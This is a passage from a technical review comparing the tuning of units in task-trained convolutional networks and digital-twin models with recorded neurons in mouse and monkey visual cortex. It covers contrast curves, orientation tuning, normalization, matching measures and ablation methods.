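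To find out why, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked at the first five convolutional layers. At each position in the image, they noted which filter responded most strongly and how often it remained the strongest at other contrasts. In the four robust networks, the strongest filter changed most often in the last layer before the first max-pooling step. In Inception-V3, for example, it stayed the same 61% of the time in that layer and between 82% and 98% of the time in the other four. They proposed that this layer absorbs the changes in contrast, so that later layers are less affected.

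All four robust networks had more than one convolutional layer before the first pooling step, and the other four had only one. This fits the proposal, but eight networks are a small sample, and three of the four robust ones belong to the same family.

Which filter wins also reveals little about the shape of a contrast curve. In a network without biases, every response is proportional to contrast, so the same filter always wins. The same filter would also always win if all responses saturated in the same way. A change of winner shows that the filters' curves differ, but different biases alone can cause this. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether units saturate.

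### Naka–Rushton fits in a network trained on an attention task

In *The Effect of Attention on Contrast Response Functions in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024) fit the Naka–Rushton function to task-trained units to study how an attention cue changes the fitted curve. They did not compare the units with recorded neurons.

Ten small networks were trained to decide whether an image contained a target line tilted by 20 degrees. Each image had two tilted lines and a central cue that pointed left or right. When the target was present, the cue pointed to it 80% of the time. The lines had one of five contrasts, from 0.0625 to 1, and the images contained random noise. The networks had three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 2,000 units.

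For each unit, the researchers first fitted the curve for trials in which the cue pointed away from the target. They then tried to fit the other trials by changing only one parameter. They called the effect response gain if changing Rmax gave the best fit, contrast gain if changing C50 did, and a baseline shift if changing the constant term did. They required an R² above 0.9 for both fits.

In the fully connected layer, 22.8% of units showed a baseline shift, 17.4% response gain and 2.3% contrast gain. Other units responded less as contrast increased, or responded less when the cue was correct. Studies of attention in animals have also found baseline shifts, response gain and contrast gain, which researchers often explain with divisive normalization. These networks had no divisive normalization, so it is not necessary to produce these changes.

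However, the networks did not have to learn to saturate, because their units used the tanh function, which levels off as its output approaches −1 or 1. The result therefore cannot be carried over to networks with rectifiers.

Response gain can also be hard to distinguish from contrast gain. At contrasts well below C50, the Naka–Rushton function is approximately Rmax · (c/C50)ⁿ. With n = 2, doubling Rmax then has the same effect as dividing C50 by 1.41. The two can be told apart only where the curve begins to level off, and with five contrasts, few points may fall in that range. The low share of contrast gain is therefore less certain than the finding that cues change the curves.

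### Adding divisive normalization

A saturating step can be added to networks that lack one. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, added two kinds of normalization to the first stage of ResNet50. They trained the networks on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and compared the units with macaque V1 on the 22 properties described above.

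One version divided each response by a learned pool of responses at nearby positions and in other channels. The other, which they call tuned normalization, used only units at the same position:

x′ = x / (1 + Σ pₖxₖ)

The weights pₖ follow a bell curve centred halfway round the list of channels, so each unit receives its strongest suppression from a different channel. If all the x values are proportional to contrast, this equation gives a Naka–Rushton curve with an exponent of 1. The network also has biases, so its curves may not have this shape.

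The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. A score of 1 in the first four rows would mean a perfect match with the distribution in monkeys.

| Measure | Unmodified | Learned pool | Tuned normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.893 ± 0.023 | 0.908 ± 0.017 | 0.907 ± 0.035 |
| Spatial frequency | 0.826 ± 0.048 | 0.840 ± 0.014 | 0.841 ± 0.013 |
| Surround modulation | 0.820 ± 0.009 | 0.860 ± 0.070 | 0.852 ± 0.020 |
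| Response magnitude | 0.790 ± 0.042 | 0.846 ± 0.019 | 0.844 ± 0.015 |
| Prediction of V1 responses | 0.295 ± 0.003 | 0.271 ± 0.014 | 0.274 ± 0.004 |

The gains for orientation and spatial frequency are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that normalization improves this tuning. The gains for response magnitude are clearer, but both versions became slightly worse at predicting V1 responses by regression.

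Normalization improved the score more when combined with other changes. The team also gave the network filters that differ from place to place, filters with an excitatory centre and inhibitory surround, and a transformation that enlarges the centre of the image, as monkey V1 does. With all four changes, the average tuning score was 0.852, compared with 0.805 for the unmodified network. Leaving out normalization lowered it to 0.820. Several of these networks matched the 22 properties better than any earlier network on the same benchmark.

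The enlarged centre helped most with predicting responses, but it is a feature of primate vision. Mice have no fovea, so enlarging the centre may not improve the match with mice as it does with monkeys. Pogoncheff and colleagues scored the networks on the same 22 properties, none of which is a contrast curve, so the experiment does not show whether the added normalization made the units saturate like neurons.

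### Networks trained on a task that mice perform

After 2023, one response to the doubts about object naming was to train networks on something mice do. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) presented a competition built around a foraging task. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional environment sees greyscale images of 86 × 155 pixels from its own point of view and receives a reward for reaching a target sphere. Mice performed the same task while experimenters recorded more than 19,000 neurons in their visual cortex.

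The Mouse vs. AI competition had two parts. One tested whether agents could still find the target when the scene looked different. Fog was the only such change they saw during training, according to the competition's NeurIPS page. The other part measured how well a linear regression could predict the activity of mouse neurons from an agent's internal responses, with representational similarity as a second measure.

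Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) won both parts with two very different networks, described in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. A network with two convolutional layers coped best with changed scenes, while one with 16 predicted neural activity best. Doing well at the mouse's task was therefore not enough to make a network the best predictor of activity in the mouse's brain. The two networks differed in more than depth, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

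The deeper network did best after about 200,000 training steps, although the team continued to 1.14 million. MouseNet's similarity to the mouse had also peaked before training was complete. It may be worth testing networks' tuning at several points during training as well as at the end.

The competition's task and recordings are more relevant to mice than ImageNet is, but its scores measure only prediction and representational similarity. Researchers would still have to show the networks gratings to compare their orientation or contrast tuning with the mouse's.

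### The missing comparison

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fitted Naka–Rushton curves to the units of a task-trained network and tested them against mouse recordings. Such a study may exist among older papers or papers published only in journals. Lima and colleagues fitted these curves to network units, but their networks were digital twins.

A network whose responses are proportional to contrast reaches half its full response at a contrast of 0.5, close to the population average that Camillo and colleagues measured in mice. Yet none of its units would saturate, whereas many of the individual mouse neurons did. A useful test would therefore compare the whole distribution of half-response contrasts, rather than only the average, and some measure of saturation, for both trained and untrained networks.

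The studies above each answer a different part of the question:

| Study | Recordings compared | What it tests | Grating tuning | Contrast curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2022) | Mouse | Whether training brings orientation selectivity closer | Yes | No |
| Dyballa and colleagues | Mouse | How response properties combine across a population | Yes | No, one contrast |
| Shi and colleagues (2019) | Mouse | Which layer is most similar | No | No |
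| Conwell and colleagues | Mouse | Whether training improves prediction | No | No |
| Nayebi and colleagues | Mouse | Effects of task and image resolution on prediction | No | No |
| Schneider and colleagues | Mouse | Prediction by networks trained to forage | No | No |
| Jang and Tong | Monkey and human | Effect of blur on spatial frequency tuning and prediction | Yes, in networks | No |
| Pogoncheff and colleagues | Monkey | Effect of added normalization | Yes | No |
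| Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner | None | How contrast changes the most active filter | No | No |
| Srivastava and Eckstein | None | How an attention cue changes contrast curves | No | Yes |

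## What has been found in networks trained to predict mouse neurons

Researchers can show gratings to a digital twin and measure the responses of either its hidden units, which correspond to no particular neuron, or its outputs, each of which predicts one recorded neuron. Lima and colleagues measured hidden units and found moderate orientation selectivity and a preference for coarse stripes. Other teams measured the outputs and compared each predicted neuron with the real one. None of these networks learned a visual task, so the results provide no direct evidence about task-trained networks.

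### Eight encoders trained on the same mice

Lima and colleagues used recordings from *Joint coding of visual input and eye/head position in V1* (Parker, Abe and colleagues, 2022). Each mouse carried an electrode array in V1 and a small camera that filmed about 120 degrees of the scene ahead. The arena contained black and white blocks, a monitor with moving spots, and walls printed with white noise and oriented gratings. The twins' training images therefore probably included gratings, though not ones that filled the image.

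The twins differed only in their visual encoder. One of the eight encoders was a small convolutional network from earlier work on the same data. The other seven were standard image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, adapted to greyscale video. Each encoder reduced a frame to 108 numbers. The recurrent stage, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) with 512 units, combined five frames taken 48 milliseconds apart, and the readouts predicted the neurons' next responses. Using three random seeds per encoder gave 24 networks and 2,592 encoder outputs to test.

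The digital twins received only video, which limited how well they could predict neurons' responses. Parker and colleagues found that eye and head position explained the firing of 29% of their 268 neurons better than a simple visual model did.

### Tuning of the hidden units

Across the encoders, the mean gOSI was 0.297 ± 0.085 and the mean preferred spatial frequency was 0.126 ± 0.050 cycles per pixel, or 0.084 ± 0.033 cycles per degree. Lima and colleagues call both values broadly compatible with published measurements from mouse V1. They did not compare distributions or run the same analysis on recorded neurons.

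The team subtracted each curve's minimum before computing gOSI, so these values are not directly comparable with most mouse values. With this subtraction, any sinusoidally tuned unit has a gOSI of 0.5. The mean was 0.297, which suggests that many units had curves with several peaks, or with a broad peak and a narrow dip.

The spatial frequency match is also weak evidence. The test grid ran from 0.007 to 0.21 cycles per degree, and the fitted preference could not fall outside it. If the units' preferences had been spread evenly over the eight tested frequencies, their mean would have been 0.067 cycles per degree, which also looks mouse-like. The video's resolution is a further limit, because 80 pixels across 120 degrees cannot show vertical stripes finer than 0.33 cycles per degree. The match also depends on which mouse study is used for comparison. The units' actual mean of 0.084 cycles per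 degree is within the range that Pham and colleagues cite, but it is at least twice the frequency that most of the neurons recorded by Ayzenshtat and colleagues preferred.

The existing data may allow a closer comparison. Parker and colleagues also head-fixed the mice, showed them white noise, and mapped the receptive fields of the same neurons. Those maps would give rough estimates of many neurons' preferred orientation and spatial frequency, which could replace the published ranges.

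### What the twins' hidden activity makes available

Lima and colleagues also tested how much visual information a linear classifier could extract from each frozen twin. For orientation, the classifier used the 108 encoder outputs to sort gratings into eight orientation bins, with a chance level of 0.125. For contrast, it detected a small striped patch flashed on a noisy background, and for motion, it judged the direction of moving dots. Both of these tests used the 512 GRU values and had a chance level of 0.5.

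| Encoder | Neural prediction | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 ± 0.091 | 0.906 ± 0.024 | 0.562 ± 0.022 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 ± 0.022 | 0.908 ± 0.020 | 0.557 ± 0.003 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 ± 0.048 | 0.868 ± 0.046 | 0.515 ± 0.006 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 ± 0.027 | 0.820 ± 0.057 | 0.505 ± 0.005 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 ± 0.043 | 0.880 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.014 |
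| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 ± 0.049 | 0.785 ± 0.083 | 0.506 ± 0.005 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 ± 0.085 | 0.865 ± 0.033 | 0.545 ± 0.009 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 ± 0.052 | 0.704 ± 0.032 | 0.510 ± 0.006 |

Neural prediction is the mean correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The ± values are standard deviations over the three seeds.

The top two rows are the study's main example of twins that predict neurons about equally well but differ in their internal representations. Their prediction scores are 0.533 and 0.527, but their orientation scores are 0.614 and 0.776. This gap in orientation scores could still be due to chance, because each twin has only three seeds and the spread for SqueezeNet is wide. AlexNet and RegNet are a second example, with prediction scores of 0.458 and 0.461 and orientation scores of 0.405 and 0.601. Together, the two pairs are reasonable evidence that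 prediction accuracy does not determine what the encoder represents.

Encoders with better prediction also tended to have better readout. Across the eight encoders, the correlation was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not quite significant. ShuffleNet contributes a lot to this pattern. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the table fall to 0.71 for contrast and 0.68 for orientation, and with seven encoders neither is significant at the 5% level.

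The twins that predicted better also spread the variance of their GRU activity over more independent patterns (prediction had a correlation of −0.81 with the exponent that measures how fast the variance falls off across patterns). This brought them closer to mouse V1, though the variance in all the twins remained more concentrated than in the mouse.

### Do tuned units explain the readout?

The links between unit tuning and readout were less consistent:

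- C50 and contrast detection: r = 0.83, p = 0.002
- gOSI and motion direction: r = 0.64, p = 0.006
- F1/F0 and motion direction: r = −0.51, p = 0.056
- gOSI and orientation: r = 0.31, p = 0.053

The p-values look too small for eight encoders. Lima and colleagues calculated them from all 24 networks with standard errors clustered by encoder, a method that tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. A plain correlation test on the eight encoder averages gives p-values of about 0.01 for C50 and contrast, 0.09 for gOSI and motion, and 0.45 for gOSI and orientation. The 95% confidence interval for the C50 correlation is about 0.30 to 0.97. The team also examined many pairs of measures, so one or two strong correlations could appear by chance. They call the relationships descriptive trends within the tested family of models.

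The weak link between gOSI and orientation readout may arise because a linear classifier can add up small differences across 108 units, so it does not need any unit to be sharply tuned. It can also use differences that disappear when the experimenter averages over phase and spatial frequency to compute gOSI.

The encoders with higher C50 values supported better detection, which is surprising because a lower C50 usually means higher sensitivity. If two units have the same maximum response and exponent, the one with the lower C50 responds more at every contrast.

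One possible reason is the noisy background. Suppose the noise drives a unit as strongly as a grating with a contrast of 0.2. With an exponent of 2, a unit with a C50 of 0.1 is already at 80% of its maximum, so the target can raise its response only a little. A unit with a C50 of 0.5 is at only 14%. The high values may instead come from units that do not saturate, since the fit gives such units an arbitrarily large C50. Encoders that predict neurons well might also have high C50 values and detect the target well for some unrelated reason.

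The experiment cannot separate these explanations, partly because the two measurements come from different stages. The team measured C50 at the encoder, with static gratings that filled the image, and detection after the GRU, with a small patch flashed in a five-frame clip. The GRU has saturating functions, so contrast responses may change between the two stages. Measuring C50 in the GRU, with the patch and noise from the detection task, would be a more direct test. The detection score is also a poor measure of how well the network detects faint targets. If the contrast axis is linear, contrasts below 0.1 make up only a tenth of the area that the score measures.

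### The missing controls

Lima and colleagues did not test untrained or task-trained versions of their encoders, so it is unclear how much of the tuning comes from learning to predict neurons. The earlier rough estimate for random filters was a gOSI of a little over 0.2 after subtracting the minimum. That estimate is for single filters, not a deep encoder, but it means 0.297 could be only modestly above an untrained baseline. Seven of the eight encoders are well-known image classifiers, so ImageNet-trained versions would be easy to obtain and test with the same gratings.

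A network's built-in structure can also determine its tuning directly. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (Ecker, Sinz and colleagues, 2018) fitted a network to 6,005 neurons from one mouse. The network had eight copies of every filter, rotated in 45-degree steps. It predicted responses to photographs better than an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of channels (correlations of 0.47 and 0.42). But its hidden units had evenly spread preferred orientations by design, so comparing that spread with the mouse's would be meaningless.

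### Tuning of the predicted neurons

The largest direct test of predicted neurons is *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, by Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025). They first trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts, including each neuron's readout, to natural-video responses from new mice. The network also received the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

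To test tuning, the team showed three of the new mice noise patterns moving in 16 directions, each pattern with a single dominant orientation. The twin received the same patterns, none of which had been in its training data. The team computed the same index, equivalent to gOSI, from the recorded and predicted responses of about 30,000 neurons, and fitted the same bell-shaped curve to find each neuron's preferred orientation.

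Predicted and recorded preferred orientations agreed closely. The median difference was 4 degrees among neurons with a predicted index above 0.5 and 7 degrees among those above 0.3, compared with about 45 degrees for unrelated orientations. The predicted strength of selectivity also matched the recordings well.

These figures cover only the 11% of neurons that passed the higher threshold and the 43% that passed the lower one. Selecting neurons by the twin's index avoids the inflation that noise causes in the recorded index, but it leaves out of the medians any neuron with sharp tuning in the mouse and flat tuning in the twin. The sample pooled V1 with three higher visual areas. The test does not show whether the twin reproduces spatial frequency tuning, because the noise patterns contain many spatial frequencies at once.

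In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of twin to study which neurons connect to each other, and checked the twin's orientation tuning against recordings. An earlier version of the paper reports excellent agreement between the predicted and recorded tuning curves of neurons with a gOSI above 0.25. More than half of the neurons matched to the anatomical data were above that threshold.

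*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* measured spatial frequency preference with pieces of photographs instead of gratings. The researchers placed 10,000 image pieces in one part of each predicted neuron's receptive field and correlated the neuron's responses with each piece's typical spatial frequency. A positive correlation means that the neuron responds more to finer detail there. Unlike a tuning curve, the correlation cannot show which frequency a neuron prefers most, and it could be zero for a neuron that prefers the middle of the range.

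### Why output tuning and hidden tuning are different tests

An experimenter can check the tuning of the twin's output by showing gratings to the mouse and recording the neuron that the output predicts. The output's tuning can match the neuron's even if no hidden unit resembles a neuron, because each output combines many hidden features.

Hidden units have no real neuron to be checked against, and their tuning is partly arbitrary. The GRU begins by multiplying the encoder's outputs z by a matrix of weights W. Replacing z with Mz and W with WM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product unchanged:

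(WM⁻¹)(Mz) = Wz

Every predicted neuron therefore responds exactly as before. The last step is linear in most of the encoders Lima and colleagues tested, so the network could have learned the mixed version just as well.

Suppose one unit responds to orientation as 1 + cos(2θ) and another as 1 − cos(2θ). One prefers vertical stripes, the other horizontal, and each has a gOSI of 0.5. Replacing them with their sum and difference gives one unit with a constant response of 2, which has no orientation preference, and another with the response 2 cos(2θ). Only one of the two units is now tuned to orientation, but the predictions are the same.

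Random starting weights, the optimization method and penalties on large weights can make training favour some such versions over others. Ecker and colleagues penalized their network for using many features per neuron, and without that penalty the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Lima and colleagues applied a comparable penalty only after the GRU, where it does not directly favour any particular set of encoder outputs.

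The weights connecting hidden features to neurons also vary between training runs, even among twins that predict the same neurons equally well. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, grouped mouse neurons by these weights and noted that the groupings from standard twins agree poorly across random seeds. They improved the agreement by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the weights into clusters, and prediction stayed about as accurate.

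The distribution of hidden-unit tuning therefore reflects the particular trained network more than the mouse. Lima and colleagues could easily add the output test by showing each twin five identical frames of a grating and measuring the responses it predicts for the neurons.

### Contrast at the output

Researchers can measure contrast curves for thousands of predicted neurons, but few of these curves have also been measured in the real neurons. In *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict how neurons in layer 2/3 of V1 in seven mice responded to photographs. They then tested more than 10,000 predicted neurons with small striped patches of varying orientation, phase, size and contrast, and with pairs of patches at right angles.

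Insensitivity to phase, suppression by large patches and suppression by a second patch at right angles were uncorrelated across groups of similar neurons. This is unexpected if divisive normalization causes both kinds of suppression, as researchers have proposed. The conclusion depends on the twin's predictions being accurate for stimuli that were not in its training data, and the team compared only the size curves, not the contrast curves, with mouse recordings. The correlation between predicted and recorded size curves was about 70% of a ceiling estimated from the recordings' noise, similar to the twin's performance on photographs.

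*Movie-trained transformer reveals novel response properties to dynamic stimuli* comes closer to testing contrast. Its digital twin, trained only on natural movies, predicted that in some V1 neurons the pattern surrounding the receptive field suppresses the response at high contrast and enhances it at low contrast. The researchers then confirmed this in recordings from mice. A twin can therefore correctly predict an effect of contrast, although this effect concerns the surround and not how a neuron's own response rises and saturates as contrast increases.

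C50 values from a twin and a mouse are comparable only if contrast is defined the same way for both. Wang and colleagues showed their stimuli on a monitor whose brightness grew roughly as the pixel value to the power of 1.73, and did not correct for this. On that monitor, a grating with a contrast of 0.5 in pixel values appears with a contrast of about 0.74 in brightness. A twin trained on the pixel values would therefore have a lower C50 in pixel contrast than the neuron has in brightness contrast, even if it reproduced the neuron's responses perfectly.

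## What a match does and does not show about units and brains

A unit and a neuron with identical tuning curves can still produce their responses in different ways and serve different functions. Each of the four claims of resemblance therefore needs its own evidence beyond the curves. A claim that an example unit matches a neuron requires an estimate of how often such a match would occur by chance, and a claim that the populations match requires comparing several properties. Testing for a shared mechanism requires further stimuli, and testing for a shared role requires experiments that remove units or silence neurons.

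### One matching curve

Interpreting a single matching curve first requires knowing how good a match chance alone would produce. Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each AlexNet unit's responses among their 362 shape images and refitted their curvature model. After shuffling, 99% of units had a correlation below 0.07 with the model. With the true order, 99% were above 0.07. The model therefore could not fit arbitrary responses equally well. Choosing the matching unit using half of the stimuli and comparing it with the neuron on the other half also guards against chance matches.

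Averaging every neuron's best match doesn't solve the problem, because large networks score well against almost anything. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two small networks whose units have nothing in common, so they score 0 against each other. A third network, twice as large, contains a copy of every unit in both. It scores a perfect 1 against each of them because the measure doesn't penalize the half of its units left unmatched.

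### Matching populations

A population of units can match neurons on one property but not on a closely related one. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) compared the last layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with published data from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. Units and neurons responded well to similar ranges of object size, most often about 1 octave in AlexNet and 1.5 in IT. But when Tripp rotated the objects, most units had several preferred angles, whereas IT neurons typically have one.

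The populations also spread their activity differently. In IT, the response to a single image is concentrated in a few neurons more strongly than each neuron's responses are concentrated on a few images. In every network layer Tripp tested, the reverse was true.

Noise can change which population appears to fit a model better. In the raw data of Pospisil and colleagues, the median fit to the curvature model was slightly higher for most AlexNet layers than for V4 neurons. After the team corrected for variability between trials, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

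### Many mechanisms, one curve

Saturation can come from division by a pool of neurons, from a ceiling on a unit's own output, or from opposing inputs. Orientation preference can come from learned filters or from random wiring. A tuning curve can't distinguish these mechanisms, but an experimenter can add stimuli that would produce different responses under different mechanisms.

Three hypothetical units each respond to a grating of contrast c with c²/(c² + 0.25). The experimenter then overlays a second grating, called a mask, at right angles to the first and with a contrast of 0.5. The mask does not directly excite any of the units.

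- The first unit divides its input by a pool that responds equally to both gratings, so its response becomes c²/(c² + 0.5² + 0.25).
- The second levels off because of its own output function, and the mask has no effect on it.
- The third also levels off by itself, but the mask activates an inhibitory input that subtracts 0.17 from its response.

| Contrast of the first grating | All three, no mask | Division, with mask | Own ceiling, with mask | Subtraction, with mask |
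|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

At a contrast of 0.5, the mask distinguishes the unit with its own ceiling from the other two, but distinguishing division from subtraction requires a low-contrast grating. The experiment therefore needs a full contrast curve both with and without the mask.

Even this result could have another explanation in an animal. Most LGN cells respond to both gratings because they are hardly selective for orientation. If such a cell saturates, the mask uses up part of its response range, and the cortical neuron receives less signal about the first grating even if no division occurs in the cortex. Recording from the LGN with the same stimuli would show how much of the effect is already present there.

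A grating that surrounds the receptive field tests for interactions across space, which a network's architecture sometimes rules out. A unit in AlexNet's first layer receives input from 11 × 11 pixels, and its normalization step pools channels at that same position. Pixels outside that square cannot affect the unit, so it cannot reproduce the surround suppression of a V1 neuron, even if its orientation tuning curve closely matches the neuron's.

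Visual memory offers a comparable case. Early visual cortex carries a weak trace of remembered images, which could come from feedback from other areas or from short-lived changes at synapses. Rademaker (2026), in *Top-down feedback can explain the existence of working memory traces*, simulated both mechanisms and tested whether each could select one item from memory and withstand visual distraction. Feedback could do both, whereas the synaptic mechanism briefly retained whatever the network had just seen, relevant or not. The simulations show which mechanism can produce the known behaviour, but direct evidence that the cortex uses it must come from recordings or interventions.

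### Rotating the units

Single-unit tuning may also reflect the arbitrary way a network divides information among its units. A researcher could rotate a digital twin's encoder outputs and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. For example, a 45-degree rotation replaces two units with their difference and sum, each divided by √2.

Rectification limits a network's freedom to replace its units with rotated ones. Suppose two filters produce sums of 1 and −1. Rectifying these gives 1 and 0, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating first and then rectifying gives 1.41 and 0. Because the two orders give different results, a layer that ends in a rectifier cannot in general swap its units for rotated ones by adjusting its own filters. It can only reorder them or multiply them by positive numbers. Most of the encoder outputs that Lima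 and colleagues measured come from a linear step, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

Neurons have a similar constraint because their firing rates cannot be negative. If one neuron fires only to vertical stripes and another only to horizontal ones, the difference between their rates is negative for one of the orientations, and a neuron would need a baseline firing rate to signal it. This constraint is a reason to expect the tuning of single neurons to be meaningful, but only a comparison between populations can show that two systems favour the same axes.

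Khosla and Williams built a measure for this purpose. It extends the earth mover's distance from single indices to whole tuning curves.

1. The researcher shows the same stimuli to both populations and writes each neuron's or unit's responses as a list of numbers, usually after standardizing them.
2. Each of the Nₓ neurons receives a weight of 1/Nₓ, and each of the N_y units a weight of 1/N_y. Both populations then have a total weight of 1, whatever their sizes.
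3. A program assigns the neurons' weight to the units. It may split a neuron's weight among several units, but it has to use all of it and give every unit exactly its share.
4. Among all such assignments P, the program finds the one with the lowest cost:

d = √(min Σ Pᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are the response lists of neuron i and unit j. Because every unit must receive its share, unmatched units in a large network worsen its score. In the example of the three networks, a similarity-based version of the measure gives the large network 0.5 against each small one instead of 1.

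The distance is sensitive to rotation. Suppose one neuron responds with 1 to vertical stripes and 0 to horizontal stripes, and a second neuron does the reverse. Their distance from two units with the same responses is 0, whichever order the units are in. If the units are instead the rotated pair, one responds with 0.71 to both stimuli and the other with 0.71 to vertical and −0.71 to horizontal stripes, and the distance without standardizing is about 0.77. A measure that ignores rotations gives 0 in both cases.

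Using soft matching, Khosla and Williams found that single-unit tuning recurs above chance in deep layers of artificial networks and in biological ones. This is evidence against the view that only population geometry matters. However, a match can be above chance and still be weak. Soft matching predicted responses in held-out mice poorly, perhaps partly because each recording contains only a small sample of the neurons.

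To estimate how closely a network's units would match mouse neurons by chance, a researcher can apply many random rotations to the units' activation space. If the original units match the neurons more closely than nearly all the rotated versions do, the agreement involves the individual units and not just the information they carry together.

Sparse regression offers a second test. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* notes that two models can make identical predictions for all images and still encode the information in different formats. It therefore uses lasso to choose k units for each prediction, then fits their weights. If a neuron's tuning equals that of one unit, k = 1 is enough. If that unit and another are replaced by a 45-degree rotation of the pair, the same prediction takes two units. A network that predicts well only when k is large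 has the information, but spreads it over units whose tuning differs from that of the neurons.

### Tuning is not use

An experimenter can test whether a network uses its tuned units by removing some of them and measuring the change in performance, a procedure called ablation. The result depends on what replaces the missing responses.

Suppose a network classifies stripes as vertical or horizontal. Units A and B both respond with 1 to vertical stripes and 0.2 to horizontal ones. Unit U always responds with 1, so it has no orientation preference. The network computes A + B − 0.5U and outputs "vertical" if the result is positive and "horizontal" otherwise. The result is 1.5 for vertical stripes and −0.1 for horizontal ones, so the network classifies both correctly.

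| Units removed | Accuracy if set to zero | Accuracy if set to their average | Accuracy after refitting the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| U | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Setting units to zero makes the untuned unit look essential and the tuned one dispensable. Setting them to their average response reverses the conclusion. Refitting the readout, with a constant term, shows that neither is needed on its own, because A and B carry the same information. Removing both A and B reduces the network's performance to chance under all three methods, so experimenters should remove groups of similar units as well as single ones. As a control, they should also remove the same number of randomly chosen units with comparable response strengths.

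Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran single-part ablations on a machine whose workings engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64, and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

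In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and removing one makes a game fail if the game needs that operation. A researcher who didn't know this could conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also ran other standard neuroscience analyses, including measuring tuning curves for individual transistors. Many of the results were surprisingly similar to those from brains, although the chip is nothing like a brain, and they did not explain how it processes information.

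As a remedy, they propose isolating one function, for example by having the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation. This is difficult in animals but easy in a network. In the twins of Lima and colleagues, an experimenter could remove the 27 most orientation-selective of the 108 encoder outputs and compare the effect with removing 27 at random. Testing orientation, contrast and motion readouts separately would show whether any loss is specific to orientation. The outcome is hard to predict because gOSI and orientation readout were only weakly related across encoders.

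Among the experiments on trained classifiers, the closest to this test is by Chowers and Weiss, who found that deep networks lost little accuracy when their first layers were frozen at random weights. But the later layers could adapt during training, so the result shows that a network can learn to do without the usual filters, but not whether a network trained with those filters uses them.

To show that units and neurons play the same role, experimenters would also have to silence mouse neurons with the tuning in question and find a similar drop in performance on a similar task. This comparison is complicated because other parts of the mouse's brain may take over the lost function, whereas a network with fixed weights cannot recover.

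### What training goals can explain

Task-trained networks can help explain why a brain has a particular tuning property. If the property appears in networks trained for one goal but not in otherwise identical networks trained for others, this supports the idea that the brain has it because it helps the brain meet a similar demand.

A property shared by networks and mice is stronger evidence for one training goal over another when the goals differ more in how often they produce it. Suppose a property appears in 9 of 10 networks trained for goal A and 1 of 10 trained for goal B. Finding it in mice then favours A over B by nine to one, if the networks are a fair guide to what each goal would produce in an animal. If the property appears in 9 of 10 networks under both goals, finding it in mice favours neither. Orientation selectivity is close to this second case, because it arises in networks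 trained with or without labels and even in randomly wired ones.

The reviewers of the AlexNet study by Pospisil and colleagues argued that the result was almost inevitable, because evolution and training had both adapted their systems to natural images. The team answered that neuroscientists had no accepted model of V4 from which to predict it. AlexNet also lacks feedback and dedicated inhibitory neurons and does not have to control movement, so critics could have called it equally unsurprising if the property had been missing. The team also noted that AlexNet's units become tolerant of shifts, as V4 neurons are, only after the network has been trained extensively, although many people expect convolutional networks to have this tolerance by design.

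These replies show that the match was not inevitable, but they do not rule out the reviewers' explanation, because the study compared only trained and untrained networks. Separating the effect of learning to name objects from the effect of seeing natural images would require comparing networks trained for several different goals.

For such a comparison to support an account of mouse vision, a few conditions have to hold:

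- The networks differ only in their goal, and the result holds across random seeds.
- The architecture does not build in the property, as the rotated filters of Ecker and colleagues built in evenly spread orientations.
- The goal resembles something mice need to do. Foraging is a better candidate than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.
- The researchers chose the property and the measure before seeing which goal would win.

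The network does not have to learn the way the mouse does, because its training stands in for evolution, development and experience together. The argument is therefore about why the tuning exists, not how it forms. Digital twins cannot support this argument because they are trained to reproduce the neurons' responses. Any neuron-like tuning they acquire comes from copying and doesn't show what the tuning is good for.

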